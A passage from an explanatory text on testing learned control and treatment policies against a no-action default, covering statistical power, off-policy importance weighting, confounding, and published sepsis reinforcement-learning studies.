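The test detected the problem only because wet floors were common. If they made up 1 per cent of runs, each arm would have 350 wet-floor runs, with three or four violations expected from coasting and seven from the learned controller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 0.01 to 0.02 with 80 per cent power takes about 2,300 wet-floor runs per arm. The engineer should therefore choose how many runs to make in each type of state, then weight the results by how often each type occurs in use.

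Testing every type separately makes a good controller more likely to fail. If the owner requires a pass in all of 20 types, and each test has a power of 80 per cent, a controller that is better than taking no action in every type will pass all the tests only about 1 per cent of the time. The engineer can increase the number of runs, allow some slack within each type, or use fewer and broader types. Broader types need fewer runs in total, but they can hide differences, as the overall average does.

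### Estimating the difference from records

A clinic can't run a treatment 35,000 times to see whether it kills people, so researchers use records of past decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. The usual method is importance weighting, which Thomas and colleagues used. It gives each run i a weight w_i, the probability of the run's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. A common version divides by the total weight, so the estimated violation probability is Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where y_i is 1 if run i ended in a violation and 0 otherwise.

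A default of doing nothing is especially hard to evaluate this way, because a single active decision gives the whole run a weight of zero. If the old controller coasted at half of its decisions and each run has ten decisions, only one run in 1,024 consists entirely of coasting, so about ten of 10,000 recorded runs would have a nonzero weight.

The remaining runs may also be unusual. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary hospital where doctors mostly treat the sick patients, who die more often than healthy ones even with treatment. The next table adds invented numbers to this example.

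| Condition | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
| Severe | 190 | 76 (40%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| All | 290 | 78 (27%) | 710 | 34 (5%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet the totals make it look very harmful. The totals mislead because severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call *confounding*. About 96 of the hospital's 1,000 patients would die if it treated them all, and about 152 would die if it treated none.

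Importance weighting recovers the second figure if the records include severity. Each untreated mild patient gets a weight of 800/700, or 1.14, and each untreated severe patient a weight of 200/10 = 20. The weighted deaths are then 28 × 1.14 + 6 × 20 = 152. But most of this total comes from six people. If two of them had survived, the estimate would have been 112. The *effective sample size* measures how far the weights concentrate on a few cases:

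ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Here it is about 203, although 710 patients went untreated. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the method would have estimated p_0 from mild patients alone, at 4 per cent. Treating everyone, with a death rate of 9.6 per cent, would then fail the relative condition even though it saves 56 lives in every 1,000. If the records leave out severity, no weighting can correct the error.

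### Sepsis treatment compared with no treatment

This problem arose in research on sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they do not agree on the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned from hospital records to choose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The paper reported that the program's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's.

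Some months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had shown that such figures may mean little. The team, which included Komorowski, trained a similar policy on records of sepsis patients and set aside 3,855 patients for testing.

| Policy | Test patients with a weight above zero | Their average stay |
|---|---|---|
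| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 intervals of four hours |
| Doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 | 6 intervals |
| For comparison: all patients | 3,855 | 13 intervals |

Never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', under one weighted estimator. Gottesman and colleagues explain that this estimator kept only patients who had received neither treatment, and these patients were at lower risk. Another estimator, which adds a model's predictions, favoured the learned policy, but the model's predictions were far too high. The model put the policy's value at about 70, when saving every patient would have given about 50 with stays of the usual length.

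They also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. Plotting mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They got the same shape for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on this scale.

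In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in which a "zero-drug" policy outperformed the doctors' policy in most of their repetitions. Komorowski and colleagues quote this finding in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), and agree that it describes the figure correctly. They give the same explanation as Gottesman's group, that the method discards everyone who received a drug and leaves the healthiest patients. They deny that this bias helped their own program, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

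Their explanation of the zero-drug result is convincing, but their defence of the program is weaker. A test of any fixed policy counts only the patients whose treatment happened to match it, and these can be unusual even if the policy gives plenty of drugs. Gottesman's learned policy recommended treatment, but the 25 patients who matched it had stays less than a third of the usual length. They also say that the program avoids decisions that doctors almost never made. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt the program from its published code, they found 15 of its 750 patient states in which doctors had chosen the recommended doses at most 1 per cent of the time. In one of these states, where patients were mostly stable, the program recommended large doses of fluid and vasopressors that doctors had chosen in 6 of 632 cases.

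Confounding can also shape the policy itself. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who receive the most treatment are also the most likely to die. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on treatment policies and found that random choices sometimes beat the learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

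Newer methods have not removed the shortage of matching patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses and a second program choose among them. They estimate that this policy scores 0.214 higher than the doctors' on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. However, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient carried two-thirds of the weight. Their estimator also uses a model's predictions, so the result does not depend on two patients alone, but the recorded outcomes can barely correct the model. The same estimator gave random treatment a value of −1.498, which is outside the possible range. Even a policy trained to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of only 2.46. Pei and colleagues report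 these figures and say that their estimates are not evidence of lower mortality.

In a clinic, existing practice is a better default for this test than no treatment, because the recorded death rate then estimates p_0 directly and only p_a has to be estimated with weights. More patients' records will match the policy if it stays close to what doctors already do, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend, and if it chooses at random among several reasonable doses.

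Testing the condition further requires a trial with both arms, the learned action and no action. A later learned policy, from the OVISS study, starts the drug vasopressin earlier than doctors do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the median dose of another vasopressor at that point was 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute under the policy, against 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI* describes the policy's estimated reduction in deaths as larger than expected, because a pooled analysis of randomised trials found a relative risk of death of 0.95 with drugs of this type (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

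A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho concerns the same decision. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* trial, each hospital alternates between a low threshold for starting vasopressin and one four times as high, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. Doctors may depart from the assigned threshold, so the trial measures the effect of recommending it, as a decision-support program would. The trial doesn't test the OVISS policy itself.

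### When the result does not transfer

Running a wrong simulator more times only makes its wrong answer more precise. Komorowski and colleagues checked their model of patients with 2.5 million simulated stays under the doctors' policy, and it predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against an actual 22.5 per cent. The match was excellent, but it tested only the default arm. When Ji and colleagues ran their rebuilt model under the learned policy, it predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which no doctor would allow. A simulator also needs checking under the learned policy, and records of the old practice can't provide that check.

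The result also depends on the mix of states. In the warehouse test, the controller passed when the floor was wet in 20 per cent of runs. If that share rises above a third, the controller's overall violation probability exceeds the default's, even though the cart has not changed. Reporting the results for each floor type also lets the owner recalculate the average for a new mix. A new policy can itself change the mix. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a policy has to work in the states its own actions lead to, and these may be rare in the data used to test it.

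The risk of the default can also change, because people adapt. Suppose coasting had a violation probability of 0.010 when workers watched for the cart. After a year with a learned controller that brakes for them, they stop watching for it. Coasting would now have a violation probability of 0.030, and the controller has one of 0.015. The controller passes when compared with the current default, but the warehouse is more dangerous than it was before the controller was introduced.

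The present figure applies to each braking decision, because a coasting cart would now meet inattentive workers. The owner needs the old figure to judge whether the controller was worth installing, and could keep that comparison up to date by leaving a similar warehouse on the old practice. Zhao recommends monitoring the system after deployment, and reviewing it or returning to the earlier one if conditions drift. But if the owner switches the controller off, the violation probability will be 0.030 until the workers start watching for the cart again.
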